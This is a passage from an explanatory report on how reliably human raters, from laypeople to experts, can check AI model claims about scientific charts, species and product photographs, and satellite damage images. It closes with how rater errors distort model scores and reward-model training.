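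On M2-Verify's medical claims, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.8% when the false version swapped "normal" and "abnormal", 61.6% when it moved a finding to a neighbouring part of the body, and 48.2% when it reversed a comparison. The model's overall medical score was almost the same without the images (71.0%) as with them (71.3%), so these scores don't show how well it read the images. This problem also affects radiograph benchmarks.

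None of the four papers tested a model from 2026, and newer models are much better at reading charts. In one example from the Stanford AIMS Lab, only 35% of the models tested, most of them now old, could name the lowest labelled mark on a vertical axis. That question comes from CharXiv, a benchmark of 2,323 charts from scientific preprints. GPT-5.5 now scores 94.6% on CharXiv, according to a leaderboard by Mercor, which supplies AI training data.

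GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Mercor's extension of the benchmark, lower than on the public questions, and other models' scores fell by similar amounts. The models may have seen some of the public questions in training, or the new questions may be harder. Either way, current models can answer most questions about ordinary research charts.

AI models do worse on the specialised charts in Surge AI's *Chartography*, such as survival curves, contour maps and engineers' Bode plots. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 71.6%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 71% and GPT-5.5 scores 31%. Surge AI designed the test around professional conventions and estimating values by eye, which earlier benchmarks mostly left out. The company also sells training data, so it has some interest in tests that models fail. But the jump from 31% to 71% suggests that this gap is closing quickly too. It is unclear whether the newest models still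 approve too many false claims, because a model can read a chart correctly and still miss that a conclusion doesn't follow from it.

### How well scientists read figures

The human scores on these benchmarks are high but come from very few people. On SciVer, two experts judged 40 claims each and made five mistakes between them. None of the mistakes were on claims that depended on a single piece of evidence, and four were on claims that needed several steps of reasoning or specialist knowledge. The claims came from eight areas of computer science, so both experts probably judged some claims outside their own subfields. On *ChartMuseum* (2025), a set of 1,162 questions about real-world charts, people scored 93%, against 63.0% for the best model at the time.

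An error rate of about 6% matters more as models improve. Half of SciVer's claims are false, but a better model might make only five false claims in a set of 100 about figures. A checker who judges 93.8% of claims correctly, whether true or false, would flag about five false claims and six true ones. More than half of the checker's objections would be mistaken, and training on them could penalise accurate descriptions. A developer could reduce these mistakes by having a second expert review only the flagged claims.

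Scientists can easily make mistakes with error bars because the same mark can have at least three meanings. It may show the standard deviation, which is how much the individual results vary. It may show the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results and describes the uncertainty in the average. Or it may show a 95% confidence interval, which for three results extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average.

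In the two-drug example, drug A averages 4.5 and drug B averages 4.0 on a scale where 4 means 10,000 bacteria and 5 means 100,000. We assume a standard deviation of 0.3 for each drug.

| What the error bars show | Drug A | Drug B | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.20 to 4.80 | 3.70 to 4.30 | Yes |
| Standard error | 4.33 to 4.67 | 3.83 to 4.17 | No |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.75 to 5.25 | 3.25 to 4.75 | Yes |

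A standard t-test on these results gives p = 0.11, so the difference between the drugs could easily be chance. A scientist who takes a gap between error bars as proof of a real difference would get this wrong if the chart showed standard errors. The four benchmarks don't report how often experts make this mistake, so a high overall score is weak evidence that experts avoid it. A developer who wants scientists to judge claims about significance should first test those scientists on examples like this.

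Scientists can also read a figure correctly when the figure itself is wrong. A western blot uses a row of dark bands to show how much of a protein each sample contains, usually with a row of control bands to show that the samples were comparable. If somebody copied the control bands from another experiment, a biologist who checks the claim "the control is equal in all lanes" will still find that it matches the picture. To discover the copy, the biologist would have to compare the bands with other images, perhaps in other papers, and would have no reason to do that in a rating task.

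Benchmarks have the same weakness. Lal and colleagues state that they rely on the integrity of the published articles, and Ansari and colleagues assume that a paper's claims are true in the context of that paper. "Supported" therefore means that the authors made the claim about their own figure. An expert who rejected the claim because they doubted the figure would be marked wrong.

### What captions, data and code can settle

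For most published charts, a checker can consult more than the image itself. A good caption states what the error bars show and how many dishes each bar represents. The methods section should give the starting number of bacteria, so the checker can tell whether drug A killed them. Some papers also include the code that drew each figure and its source data, a file of the numbers used to make it.

With the source data, a rater can calculate a chart's values instead of reading them off the axis, but could still make a mistake. The file for the bacteria chart might list drug A's three dishes as 15,800, 31,600 and 63,100. Their ordinary average is about 37,000, but the bar shows 32,000 because the scientists averaged the logarithms. The analysis code would show this, and whether they had left out a fourth dish. A lay rater probably couldn't follow the code, but a programmer with no knowledge of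 bacteria could.

A rater can use the data and code behind a chart to check whether it matches the recorded numbers, but not whether the experiment was well designed or the numbers are genuine. The data and code are only partly useful for checking conclusions. For example, if drug A worked in a dish, a rater couldn't tell from them whether it would work in a patient.

Finding the relevant passage also takes time. Zhao and colleagues gave two PhD candidates up to five hours to answer 50 questions about diagrams, or six minutes per question, with the paper available. The people who wrote the MISS-QA questions had seen only the diagram, abstract and introduction, and the paper did not contain the answer to 398 of the 1,500 questions. The PhD candidates scored 85% on these unanswerable questions. The best model overall, o4-mini, scored 33.8%, mostly because it answered anyway. Gemini-2.5-Flash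 scored 88.0% on them but did much worse than o4-mini on the answerable questions, so it may have declined to answer too readily. A rating form for scientific figures needs a "the paper doesn't say" option, and some test items to check whether raters use it properly.

Often a rater has none of this material. A user may upload a screenshot of a chart with the caption cropped off, or a slide from a talk about unpublished work. The rater can still measure the bars if the axis is labeled, but can't tell what the error bars mean, so they should not approve a claim that one drug is significantly better than another.

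Source files help least when a panel of the figure is itself a specialist image, such as a microscope photograph or a CT scan. The original file is a sharper copy of the same picture. It may show that somebody adjusted the contrast or cut out a lane of a blot, but a rater who can't recognise an abnormal cell in the printed figure is unlikely to recognise it in the original.

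## Who can check the identification of a species or a product?

A person checking the identification of a mushroom in a photograph may still have the mushroom and be able to turn it over. They often need to, because look-alike species can differ in a feature that the photograph doesn't show. Computer-vision researchers call a distinction fine-grained when two classes look alike overall and differ only in some detail, as do two species of brown sparrow or two models of the same phone. To check a fine-grained claim, a person has to know which detail matters and have a picture that shows it.

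### Two parasol mushrooms

Suppose a user photographs a large, scaly mushroom on a lawn from above, and a model identifies it as a shaggy parasol, which many people eat. The false parasol looks almost the same from above and causes severe vomiting. The most dependable difference is spore colour, which is white in the shaggy parasol and green in the false one. A young false parasol has white gills that turn greenish as the spores ripen, so a photograph of the underside might not help either. The user would have to leave the cap gills-down on a sheet of paper for several hours and check the colour of the powder it drops.

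A lay rater who compares the photograph with online pictures of shaggy parasols will find that it matches and will probably approve the answer. A specialist in fungi may see nothing more in the photograph than the rater does, but should reply that it isn't enough to identify the species, because the specialist knows what evidence is missing.

Spore colour distinguishes these two species, but it is not a general test of whether a mushroom is safe. The death cap, which can kill, also has white spores, so a rater who had learned that white spores mean a safe mushroom could approve an answer that calls it safe.

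### Novices, birdwatchers and bumblebee experts

Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, gave the same quizzes to paid Mechanical Turk workers and to birdwatchers. Each quiz showed ten photographs of sparrows or shorebirds. Participants chose from 37 kinds of sparrow or 32 kinds of shorebird and could browse a gallery of each. The majority vote of ten paid workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. A single birdwatcher was more accurate than this pooled answer, and typically took about 8 seconds per image, compared with 19 for a worker.

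The paid workers did as well as volunteers from the birding community at a different task, marking 11 parts of a bird's body. A lay rater can evidently point to a sparrow's crown without knowing the species. The birdwatchers in the quiz may have been unusually good, since they chose to take it after seeing it on the Facebook page of eBird, a site where people log their sightings.

Bumblebee experts did much worse in an experiment with drawings. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (2016), Austen, Bindemann and colleagues tested 40 non-experts and seven experts recruited through a bumblebee conservation organisation. The experts could name about 21 bumblebee species from memory, while the non-experts averaged less than one. Both groups judged whether each of 20 pairs of illustrations from two field guides showed the same species. The experts were right 56% of the time, and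 the non-experts did about as well. Half the pairs matched, so always answering "same" would have scored 50%.

The experts answered "don't know" 11% of the time, more than twice as often as the non-experts. When they gave an answer, they were right about 63% of the time, compared with at most 60% for the non-experts. They were also more consistent when they saw the same pairs again. Seven people are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences, and the task may have been a poor test of expertise. For matching pairs, participants had to recognise the same bee in two artists' drawings, without the cues that experts use outdoors, such as behaviour and time of year.

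Experts do far better with several photographs of a real bee. In *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs*, Colgan, Hatfield and colleagues (2024) had an expert identify 1,418 bees from four to six field photographs each. The expert could name the species for 92.4%. For 486 of the bees, the researchers also had a separate identification from the captured specimen, and the two identifications matched 95.1% of the time.

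A second expert then examined 23 of the 24 specimens behind the mismatches, agreeing with the original identification from the specimen for 11, with the identification from photographs for 10, and with neither for the other two, which the expert assigned to a third species. In disputed cases, identifying a bee from the specimen was therefore hardly more reliable than identifying it from good photographs. Colgan and colleagues put the error rate at about 2.5% for each method. The true rate could be higher, because they could only detect an error when the two identifications differed.

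Expert accuracy also depends heavily on the species. Austen and colleagues cite a study of dinoflagellates, a group of single-celled plankton, in which experts averaged 72% but ranged from 38% to 95% across species. Experts may also misjudge what others find difficult. In *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception*, a study of a website for bumblebee sightings, experts generally ranked species as easier to identify than ordinary users did. A developer who asks an expert which species lay raters can identify may therefore get an overly optimistic answer.

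### What happened when the public labelled animals

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition models. Its builders searched the web for the name of each class and had members of the public confirm which pictures showed it, a task close to checking a model's answer.

For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists to recheck 13,450 of these pictures, covering 269 classes of wild animal. The specialists found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in some classes nearly every label was wrong.

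| ImageNet class | Share of pictures wrong | What many of the wrong pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | At least 96% | Pet ferrets, a different species |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
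| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

Only some of these mistakes look like failures to see a small difference. A kit is a young fox of any species, so a worker who approved a picture of a young red fox as a "kit fox" had probably misunderstood the name. Additional workers would probably have misunderstood it too. A rater checking a model's answer could make the same mistake, and would need to look up what "kit fox" means before looking at the picture.

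The 12.3% is probably an underestimate, because Luccioni and Rolnick kept the original label when their specialists tied. The specialists agreed fairly well, at 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But some pictures had no single right label. For example, a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, and ImageNet has a class for each. One specialist explained that whether a katydid counts as a cricket depends on how broadly you define "cricket".

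The whole check cost nearly $10,000, or about 74 cents per picture, even though two or three specialists looked at most of the pictures. Specialist time is therefore less of an obstacle here than with the brain scans in the S-Chain study.

Non-specialists also throw out correct pictures. Mechanical Turk workers filtered the web search results that became CUB-200-2011, a widely used set of bird photographs. Experts who reviewed the set for Van Horn and colleagues found 494 errors, about 4.4% of the set. The workers had also rejected an average of 11.6% of the correct pictures of each species, according to a check of the original search results. The rejected pictures tended to be the difficult ones, so the dataset makes birds look easier to identify than they are.

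### How two votes make a record "research grade"

On iNaturalist, a website and app, people post photographs of wild organisms and anyone can suggest a name. iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* lists the conditions for a "Research Grade" record. The record needs a date, a location, and a photograph or sound recording of a wild organism. At least two people must identify the organism, and more than two thirds of those who do must usually agree on the species. They don't need any qualifications.

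Suppose the person who photographed the parasol calls it a shaggy parasol and one other user agrees. The record becomes Research Grade. If a third user calls it a false parasol, agreement falls to exactly two thirds, which isn't enough, and the record loses its status. If the first two users never change their votes, "false parasol" would need five votes to become Research Grade, because four out of six is still exactly two thirds, while five out of seven is 71%.

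Most Research Grade records seem to be right. In early 2024, iNaturalist staff drew 1,000 records at random and asked users with some record of correctly identifying the same species or group to identify them again. *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that 2% of the Research Grade records were wrong and 3% were uncertain. Two later rounds, each with 10,000 records, also gave an accuracy of 95%.

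That average comes mostly from common species, many of them easy to recognise. iNaturalist (2024) estimated that 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct (margin of error 68% to 91%), but it had too few records of rare species to make an estimate. The checkers could also see the names that earlier users had given, which may have made them more likely to agree. An earlier analysis on the site's forum, *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, found that about 85% of Research Grade records were correct, with 91% for birds and 65% for insects.

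A study's accuracy figure can depend more on how it counts uncertain records than on how it counts errors. White, Soltis and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, checked up to 500 Research Grade records from each of ten plant families in the southeastern United States. They judged 84.3% correct, 1.3% incorrect and 13.9% "unsure", often because the photographs lacked the flowers or fruit needed to identify the plant. Excluding the unsure records and a few with outdated names raises accuracy to over 98%. A rater who approved one of the unsure records might well be right, but the photograph wouldn't have shown enough to confirm the identification.

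Wrong identifications often still have the right genus, the group just above species. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes a check by 50 experts in which 97% of Research Grade plant records were correct and 83% of the errors had the right genus. The right genus may be good enough for a map of plant life, but it isn't enough to tell whether a mushroom is safe to eat, since the shaggy parasol, which people eat, and the poisonous false parasol belong to the same genus.

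### When later users copy earlier ones

The two-thirds rule works best when people identify a photograph independently. Suppose two users each have a 60% chance of telling a pair of look-alikes apart. They will both be right 36% of the time and both be wrong 16% of the time, so 69% of the records on which they agree will be correct. If the second user copies the first, they will agree on every record and only 60% will be correct, but the Research Grade label will look the same.

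Users can copy mistakes from iNaturalist's own AI. It suggests names based on existing Research Grade records, according to *Determining Minnesota bee species' distributions and phenologies*. If an observer accepts a wrong suggestion and another user agrees without checking, the mistake becomes Research Grade and can influence later suggestions. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* (Rosa, Cavallari and Salvador, 2022) describes users who endorse the AI's wrong suggestions for Brazilian snails and slugs.

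In the forum thread *"Seen Nearby" vision suggestions often lead to incorrect identifications*, a user recalls an active identifier of paper wasps who was right perhaps 50–60% of the time. Others treated this person as an expert, the errors got into the AI's suggestions, and correcting them took much of a year. This is one user's recollection, so it shows that errors can spread this way but not how often they do.

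A lack of dissent is also weak evidence that a name is right. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of organisms*, 85% of the British observations from iSpot, a similar site, only ever received one proposed name. Many were presumably easy to identify, but some may have had no second opinion because nobody else knew the group.

### Specimens and DNA

Some species cannot be told apart in any photograph. Austen and colleagues left two British bumblebees out of their experiment because earlier research had found them visually inseparable. Rosa and colleagues excluded one slug from their list of the most commonly recorded species because distinguishing it from its relatives requires dissection or DNA analysis. If a model confidently names one of these species from a photograph alone, a lay rater with a list of inseparable species could mark the answer as unsupported.

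DNA barcoding can distinguish many such species. A laboratory reads a short, standard stretch of an organism's DNA and looks for the closest match in a library of sequences from identified specimens. Closely related species may share a barcode, and a match will give the wrong name if somebody misidentified the library specimen. The method needs a piece of the organism, so it can't help with a photograph that a stranger uploads. A developer could use it to build a test set by photographing organisms before sending samples to a laboratory.

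A specimen in a collection is easier to re-examine than a photograph, but its label may also be wrong. White and colleagues also checked scanned images of pressed plants from herbaria, which are botanists' reference collections. They judged 3.3% of the identifications incorrect, compared with 1.3% for iNaturalist. The comparison isn't quite fair to the herbaria, because most pressed plants had only one image and a botanist with the actual plant could have examined it under a microscope.

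### Pills, bolts and handbags

Manufacturers often mark their products with a number or code, so a lay rater can sometimes check a product's identification by looking up the mark. This is rarely possible with an animal such as a sparrow.

| Claim about a photograph | What a lay rater can do | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "This tablet is 30 mg of oxycodone." | Look up the letters and numbers on the tablet | A chemical test |
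| "This is an M8 bolt." | Count the threads against a ruler, if there is one in the picture | A thread gauge |
| "This laptop is the 2024 version." | Read the model number, if it is visible | The manufacturer's records |
| "This handbag is genuine." | Compare it with pictures of real ones | The manufacturer's inspection |

A small amount of knowledge can replace expertise in identifying some products, such as bolts. An M8 bolt is 8 mm across and a 5/16-inch bolt is 7.9 mm, so they look the same. With standard coarse threads, though, ten threads take up 12.5 mm on the M8 bolt and 14.1 mm on the 5/16-inch bolt. A rater with no engineering training can measure that if someone tells them to count the threads.

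Tablets are harder to check because a fake can carry the same imprint as the real drug. In the United States, most tablets have an imprint that identifies the drug and its maker. Counterfeiters press the imprint of a common oxycodone tablet into pills that contain fentanyl, a far stronger opioid. A rater can confirm that a tablet has the markings of oxycodone, but neither the rater nor a pharmacist can tell from a photograph what is in a good copy. A developer could reward a model for saying that a tablet has oxycodone markings and penalise it for saying what the tablet contains.

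Serial numbers have a similar weakness. A manufacturer can say whether it ever issued a number, but a counterfeiter can copy a real one onto thousands of handbags. If two handbags turn up with the same number, at least one is probably fake, but the number doesn't show which one.

There is little evidence on how well people can check products from photographs. Few published studies seem to have compared lay raters' and professional authenticators' verdicts on the same pictures with those of a laboratory or manufacturer. Van Horn and colleagues suggested that enthusiasts could label shoes and aircraft as birdwatchers label birds, but measured people's accuracy only on birds. Companies also have a reason to keep the details that reveal a fake secret, since counterfeiters would be able to read any published research.

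The bird results may not carry over to counterfeits, because counterfeits, unlike birds, are made to deceive. A shoe collector probably knows more about stitching and typefaces than ten lay raters do, but counterfeiters can learn what collectors look for and copy it. Until a study compares collectors with lay raters on counterfeits, developers should test authenticators on items of known origin before relying on their labels.

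## Who can check a claim about a satellite image?

Visiting the place shown in a satellite image could settle many claims about the image. But the place may be far away or cut off by a flood, and it may have changed since the satellite passed over. Most checkers therefore work from the image alone, and few are used to seeing the world from directly above.

### Why overhead images are hard to read

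People learn to recognise a house by its walls, windows and door, but a satellite usually shows little more than the roof. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) lists further difficulties: objects can point in any direction, the level of detail varies between images, and each type of sensor adds its own distortions. Vision-language models may have a similar handicap. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are heavily biased towards ground-level photographs.

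Shadows can make a valley look like a ridge. People expect light to come from the top of a picture, but on a north-up image of Europe the sun is towards the bottom. The season matters too, since a ploughed field in winter can look like land cleared for building.

Colours can also mislead. Many satellites record near-infrared light, which people can't see and analysts often display as red. Healthy plants reflect a lot of it, so a green wheat field looks bright red in one of these "false-colour" images, and a lay rater might take it for bare clay. A colour key would prevent that mistake, but reading radar images takes more training. Radar satellites send out microwaves and measure the echo. Calm flood water looks black because it reflects the microwaves away from the satellite, and a smooth runway looks black for the same reason.

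### "These buildings were destroyed"

Suppose a model makes this claim about a village after a storm, where one house measures 10 by 12 metres. If each pixel is one metre across, the house fills 120 pixels, and a missing sheet of roofing may be a single pale dot. With pixels 30 centimetres across, typical of sharp commercial satellite images, the house fills about 1,300 pixels, and a viewer can see a hole in the roof. In a drone image with pixels 3 centimetres across, the house fills about 130,000 pixels, and individual tiles can be visible.

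Higher resolution doesn't reveal damage hidden by a roof. For example, a flood can destroy the inside of a ground floor and leave the roof intact. A collapsed storey may show up only in the building's shadow. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a nine-metre building casts a nine-metre shadow, which shortens if the building drops.

The rater also has to know what "destroyed" means. On the Joint Damage Scale, which researchers wrote for overhead images, the word covers buildings that have completely collapsed, burned out or disappeared. A house with part of its roof missing counts only as "major damage".

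"Were destroyed" also implies that the storm caused the destruction, which one image can't show. An empty plot may have held a house that the storm swept away or one that its owner demolished the year before. The rater needs an earlier image to tell, but Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that it may be out of date or not exist.

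A rater can judge the wrong building if the outlines on the image are misplaced. Annotation tools usually take these outlines from an existing map, which may not line up with the new image. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) reports a mismatch of up to 5 metres in an image of the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquake. Guessing whether a building was damaged from its surroundings would have been unreliable there, because 75 of the 176 damaged or destroyed buildings stood among intact neighbours.

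### When surveyors visited the buildings

After Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, volunteers for OpenStreetMap, an online map that anyone can edit, tagged buildings as destroyed, damaged or undamaged from satellite images. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) compared their tags with a field survey of 1,340 buildings. The surveyors had maps of the buildings but couldn't see the volunteers' tags.

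| Volunteers' tag | Share of buildings | What the surveyors found |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 33% | 16% destroyed, 43% major damage, 25% partial damage, 15% undamaged |
| Damaged | 29% | 8% destroyed, 71% major or partial damage, 21% undamaged |
| Undamaged | 38% | 50% destroyed or with major damage |

Only 36% of the tags were right, even though "undamaged" counted as correct for a building with partial damage. If the volunteers had assigned the same number of each tag at random, about 34% would have been right. The table also implies that they correctly tagged only about 70 of the roughly 190 destroyed buildings.

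The field survey also had faults. The surveyors were local university students who had been trained for the task but may have had no background in construction or damage assessment. They started 20 days after the typhoon, when the volunteers had already finished. Some owners may have repaired their houses by then, which would make correct "destroyed" tags look like exaggerations. But repairs can't explain why half the buildings tagged "undamaged" had major damage or worse.

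Researchers re-examined the satellite images of a small sample of those "undamaged" buildings. In most cases they couldn't see the serious damage either, even though they knew the surveyors had found it. They judged the volunteers to be at fault for only 20% of the tags they reviewed. A specialist would probably have missed most of the same damage.

The false "destroyed" tags are harder to explain. At a resolution of one metre, a habitable house with a badly damaged roof can look destroyed. But the volunteers exaggerated most in Tacloban, the city that dominated the news, and IMPACT Initiatives suggests that the coverage led them to expect destruction. In Carles, where they had first mapped the buildings from pre-typhoon images, they didn't exaggerate any damage, though only 39% of the tags were right.

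Scientists did no better at assessing damage remotely after the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. IMPACT Initiatives cites a study in which the accuracy of a worldwide network of scientists was also 36%, and they missed 64% of the buildings that a field survey classed as damaged. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, agreement (kappa) between image-based assessments and field observations was 0.22 for satellite images and 0.31 for aerial photographs. The studies used different damage scales, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but in all three, people working from images missed a lot of damage.

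A simpler question and a different kind of disaster can give much better results. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that trains a model on an analyst's labels for part of a satellite image, then uses the model to assess the rest. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, an earlier version of this method only had to separate damaged buildings from intact ones. Field data confirmed damage to 86% of the buildings it flagged, and it found 80% of the damaged ones. A similar map of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey did worse when independent researchers tested it on health facilities. It seldom flagged undamaged facilities but missed many damaged ones. One likely reason is that tornadoes tear off roofs, while earthquakes can crack the walls and columns underneath them.

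### Checking a satellite image against a drone image

Ground surveys are scarce, so researchers sometimes compare satellite images with sharper drone images. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, compared the two for 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes. Annotators labelled the satellite images on the Joint Damage Scale without seeing the drone images. A reviewer then checked each image section, and a committee reviewed every building.

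After that checking, 32% of the satellite labels still differed from the drone labels when the researchers used the satellite image closest in time. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, but 29% of the buildings had no satellite label that matched the drone label. When the labels differed, the satellite label usually showed less damage. Of the buildings with major damage in the drone images, about 2.4 times as many got a milder satellite label as got the same one.

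Both sources gave about the same number of "destroyed" buildings. That is encouraging for a claim such as "about 200 buildings were destroyed", but less so for a claim about a particular house, because the two sources may have labeled different houses as destroyed. GISCorps, a network of volunteer mapping professionals, reports a similar problem from Hurricane Sandy. On 662 of the hardest damage images, experts used each rating about as often as members of the public did, but the two groups' majority verdicts matched on only 63% of the images.

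Drone images can also mislead. Most of those in these datasets look straight down, so they miss flood damage under a roof. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images instead of ground inspections. People mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result, according to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite.

Two satellite images of the same building got different labels only 7.4% of the time. The labels are probably less reliable than this suggests, because the committee saw all the satellite images of a building together and could make the labels match.

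### How much a second look changes

*Looks Can be Deceiving* measures how often checkers looking at the same image overrule one another. Its 187 annotators, all but eight of them school pupils, labelled damage in satellite, aircraft and drone images. A committee later changed 37.0% of their satellite labels and 25.3% of their aircraft labels. When a single reviewer had corrected the labels first, the committee still changed 20.9% of satellite labels, 14.1% of aircraft labels and 6.9% of drone labels. Manzini and colleagues therefore recommend spending more reviewing time on the less detailed images. This would make the labels more consistent, but a committee can still approve a satellite label that a sharper image contradicts, as the drone comparison shows.

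*xBD* (2019), the dataset that introduced the Joint Damage Scale, reports a much lower error rate. Experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the US disaster agency FEMA checked random samples and found 2–3% of the labels wrong. The labels had already been reviewed, and many were easy because most buildings in the dataset are undamaged. The experts also worked from images, so the 2–3% excludes any damage the images didn't show.

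The scale that emergency mapping services use lets professional analysts label doubtful cases "possibly damaged". An analyst may choose this label because there is debris nearby or the house next door has collapsed. Cioppa and colleagues argue that it describes the analyst's uncertainty and shouldn't count as a level of damage. They cite a suggestion to convert it to "intact" for training. This is convenient but treats an uncertain case as a definite one, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly reporting damage.

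### Forest, farmland or scrub

Geo-Wiki is a website where volunteers use Google Earth images to classify land cover, such as forest, crops or water. In a 2011 competition, they chose from ten types of land cover for each square, which was one kilometre wide. *Comparing the Quality of Crowdsourced Data Contributed by Expert and Non-Experts* (See, Comber and colleagues, 2013) checked their answers at 299 places where three experts had agreed on the type. It compared 29 volunteers who had a background in remote sensing or a related field with 33 who had little or none.

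| Share of answers that matched the three experts | First 99 places | Next 100 | Last 100 (farmland, sharper images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a background in the field | 69.2% | 72.3% | 84.6% |
| Other volunteers | 62.4% | 61.9% | 65.9% |

The overall gap between experts and non-experts widened from about 7 percentage points to 19, although See and colleagues conclude that the non-experts improved faster, which was true of scrubland. The gap widened partly because the last set contained only farmland, which the experts had recognised better from the start. In that set, the experts correctly identified 86.5% of the cropland squares and the non-experts 63.0%.

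Experts and lay raters did about equally well at estimating how much human activity a square showed, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Roads and houses are familiar to everyone, but telling scrub from grassland takes practice. Even the experts matched the reference answer only about half the time when they chose scrub.

The website occasionally showed volunteers a square they had already classified. Experts chose the same type of land cover again 75.7% of the time and non-experts 76.7%, so a developer who asked the same expert twice would often get two different answers. Volunteers who felt sure of their answers were only about three percentage points more accurate than volunteers overall.

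Disagreement can look much smaller if researchers count pixels. For *BD Open LULC Map* (2025), two groups of annotators mapped land cover in Dhaka, and their maps differed on only 3.93% of the pixels. Most pixels on such a map are probably well inside a lake or a built-up block, where annotators have little to dispute. Specialists then reviewed areas the two groups had agreed on and labelled the disputed areas themselves.

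The Geo-Wiki reference answers also came from people looking at images, so any mistake the three experts shared, such as calling dry grassland "scrub", would have counted as correct. *A global dataset of crowdsourced land cover and land use reference data*, which describes a later collection, warns that its labels aren't good enough on their own to validate other maps.

### Evidence from outside the image

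Field visits can correct such habits, but they are expensive. Sampling for LUCAS, a European land survey, cost €6.42 million, according to *Crowdsourcing*. A surveyor also sees only a small part of a one-kilometre square (100 hectares), and a crop may be gone before the surveyor arrives.

Other images are cheaper, and each kind suits different claims. An earlier image can show whether a bare slope is a fresh landslide or an old quarry. A later one may show a roof under repair, which suggests the storm damaged it, though the owner may have been renovating. Radar works at night and through cloud, but its images blur the edges of buildings. A drone can fly low and photograph the walls if the weather and aviation rules allow it.

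### What the tests of vision-language models leave out

Tests of vision-language models on satellite images have grown large, but their reference answers mostly don't come from observations on the ground. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 models with 44,210 questions and instructions that people had verified by hand. That verification should remove answers that plainly contradict the image, but it can't remove a wrong answer that fits the image, such as "undamaged" for a flooded house with an intact roof. For *RSVLM-QA* (2025), GPT-4.1 graded the models by comparing their answers with the reference answers, so any mistake in a reference answer affected the scores.

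*VLRS-Bench* (2026) found that models did poorly at linking what a satellite image shows to its physical causes. These tests all predate the newest models, which may do better. But when people made the labels from the same images, a higher score would still not show how often a model is right about what is on the ground. In the hurricane study, a model that matched every satellite label would have contradicted the drone labels on about a third of the buildings, and nobody could say which labels were correct.

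Researchers can test whether a model's damage rating depends on the building or its surroundings. Cioppa and colleagues describe xFBD, a set of 8,027 image pairs, each made by pasting a damaged building into an undamaged neighbourhood. If a model labels the building intact, it may be relying on the houses around it. The test needs no site visit. But nearly all the pasted buildings were destroyed or badly damaged, so it can't show how a model handles minor damage.

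As with radiographs, "no damage is visible from above" is a weaker claim than "the house is undamaged", which also covers the walls and the ground floor. If the model had only a satellite image, a lay rater can mark the second claim as unsupported without knowing anything about buildings.

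## What does a model learn from raters who cannot judge its answers?

Developers often score a model by how many of its answers match raters' labels. If the labels contain mistakes, the model can lose points for correct answers, and training on those labels can teach it the mistakes. The harm depends on how many mistakes the raters make and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Scoring a model against a fallible rater

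Suppose a model and a rater both say whether each of many films shows an opacity. The model is right with probability a, the rater is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability ar, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − r), because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The model's measured score is therefore

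agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the rater is right 85% of the time, a perfect model scores 85%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 78%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 71%. The scores are too low and too close together, but they rank the models correctly. A developer who knows r can also recover the true accuracy:

a = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

This stops working when the model shares the rater's mistakes. Suppose the rater mislabels 15 of 100 films. A model that copies all the rater's answers scores 100%, although it is right on only 85 films. A second model is wrong on ten films, all among the rater's 15, and scores 95%. A perfect model scores 85%. The scores rank the three models in reverse order of accuracy. A model trained on the rater's labels is likely to share some of the mistakes, for instance if the rater regularly takes a certain rib for an opacity.

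### Random mistakes in preference comparisons

The same formula applies to preference comparisons if a is how often the reward model gives the better report the higher score, and r is how often the rater picks that report. To see what the reward model learns, suppose raters pick report A over report B with probability p. If the reward model scores A higher than B by d points, its average loss is

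average loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

This is lowest when σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p / (1 − p)).

| How often raters pick the correct report | Lead the reward model learns to give it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 85% | 1.73 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.85 |

Random mistakes by raters shrink the correct report's lead, but they don't reverse it unless raters are wrong more than half the time. When raters are right 70% of the time, the correct report leads by 40 votes in every 100 on average. At 55% it leads by 10, and the developer needs about 19 times as many comparisons to detect the lead with the same confidence. With enough data, a reward model can still become more accurate than any of the raters who trained it.

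### When raters choose the fluent report

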